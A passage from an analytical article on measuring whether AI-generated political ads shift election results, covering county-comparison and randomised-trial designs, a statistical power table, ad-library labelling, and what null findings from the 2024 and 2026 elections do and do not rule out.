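The same reasoning applies to campaign spending in general. Republicans outspent Democrats by more than $400 million and had the financial edge in every race that mattered, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026). At $200 a vote, $400 million would buy about two million votes, less than 2% of a midterm electorate, so a party can get its money's worth from advertising and still lose badly.

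### Designs that could answer the question

#### Neighbouring counties

Researchers could compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, as Sides and colleagues did for television ads in general. They would need to count the AI ads and ordinary ads each side aired in every market, using the Wesleyan list to identify known AI ads and commercial trackers to count airings. They would also need to adjust for the total number of ads, so that the estimate measures the effect of replacing an ordinary ad with an AI ad.

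The national mood affects both counties in a pair, so comparing them removes its effect. Sponsors' preference for close races also matters less, because both counties are in the same race.

One election cycle of AI ads could reveal a serious backlash, but it couldn't distinguish ads that work 80% as well as ordinary ones from ads that work equally well. Airing 500 more ordinary Senate ads in one market than in its neighbour would add about 0.2 to 0.3 points, and AI ads that were 20% weaker would add about 0.05 points less. Sides and colleagues needed more than 4,500 races to estimate the effect of advertising as a whole. If coders failed to recognise some AI ads, they would also count them as ordinary, making any difference harder to detect.

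#### Randomised versions

A campaign could get a cleaner answer by randomly assigning whole areas to see either AI-made or human-made ads. It would make both versions from the same script, one with AI and one with a film crew.

The number of areas affects how small a difference such a trial could detect. In the table, the spread is an assumed value for how much the change in the vote since the last election varies between areas for reasons unrelated to the trial. The last column gives the smallest difference between versions that the trial would detect four times out of five.

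| Areas drawn by lot | Areas per version | Assumed spread (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 television markets in one large state | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 210 television markets nationwide | 105 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 small areas reached by streaming or online ads | 1,000 | 3 | 0.4 |

Even the largest of these trials would be too small to detect the likely difference in effect between two versions of an ad. It would be more useful for testing whether AI ads provoke a backlash against the candidate, because that effect could be larger. Party committees already buy ads across the country, so they could get more precise estimates by running the same trial in many races and pooling the results.

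Brennen and colleagues suggest a much easier improvement. If Meta and Google added a yes-or-no field for AI to the ad data that researchers can download, outsiders could at least identify the labelled AI ads and see where they ran. Ads whose sponsors hide their use of AI would still go uncounted.

### What a null result rules out

When researchers report no measurable effect, the smallest effect they could have detected matters as much as the finding. If an analyst can predict a Senate result to within about three points from the state's history, the candidates and the national mood, an AI campaign would have to move the vote by about six points to stand out from ordinary forecasting error in one race. Averaging 36 races would cut that to about one point if the errors were independent, but they are not, because a misjudged national mood affects all the races at once.

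The reviews of 2024 and the results of 2026 are therefore good evidence against the largest effects people feared or hoped for, such as a deepfake shifting a national election by many points or AI ads making up for a party's unpopularity. Experiments and field trials had already shown that effects of that size were unlikely, and the election results confirm this. But the results provide almost no information about shifts of a few tenths of a point, which is the effect earlier estimates found for most political advertising.

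A few tenths of a point seldom matter, but they can decide close contests. In Texas, a tenth of a point is about 8,000 votes. Labour won the London seat of Hendon by 15 votes in the British election for which the Turing researchers found no meaningful effect.
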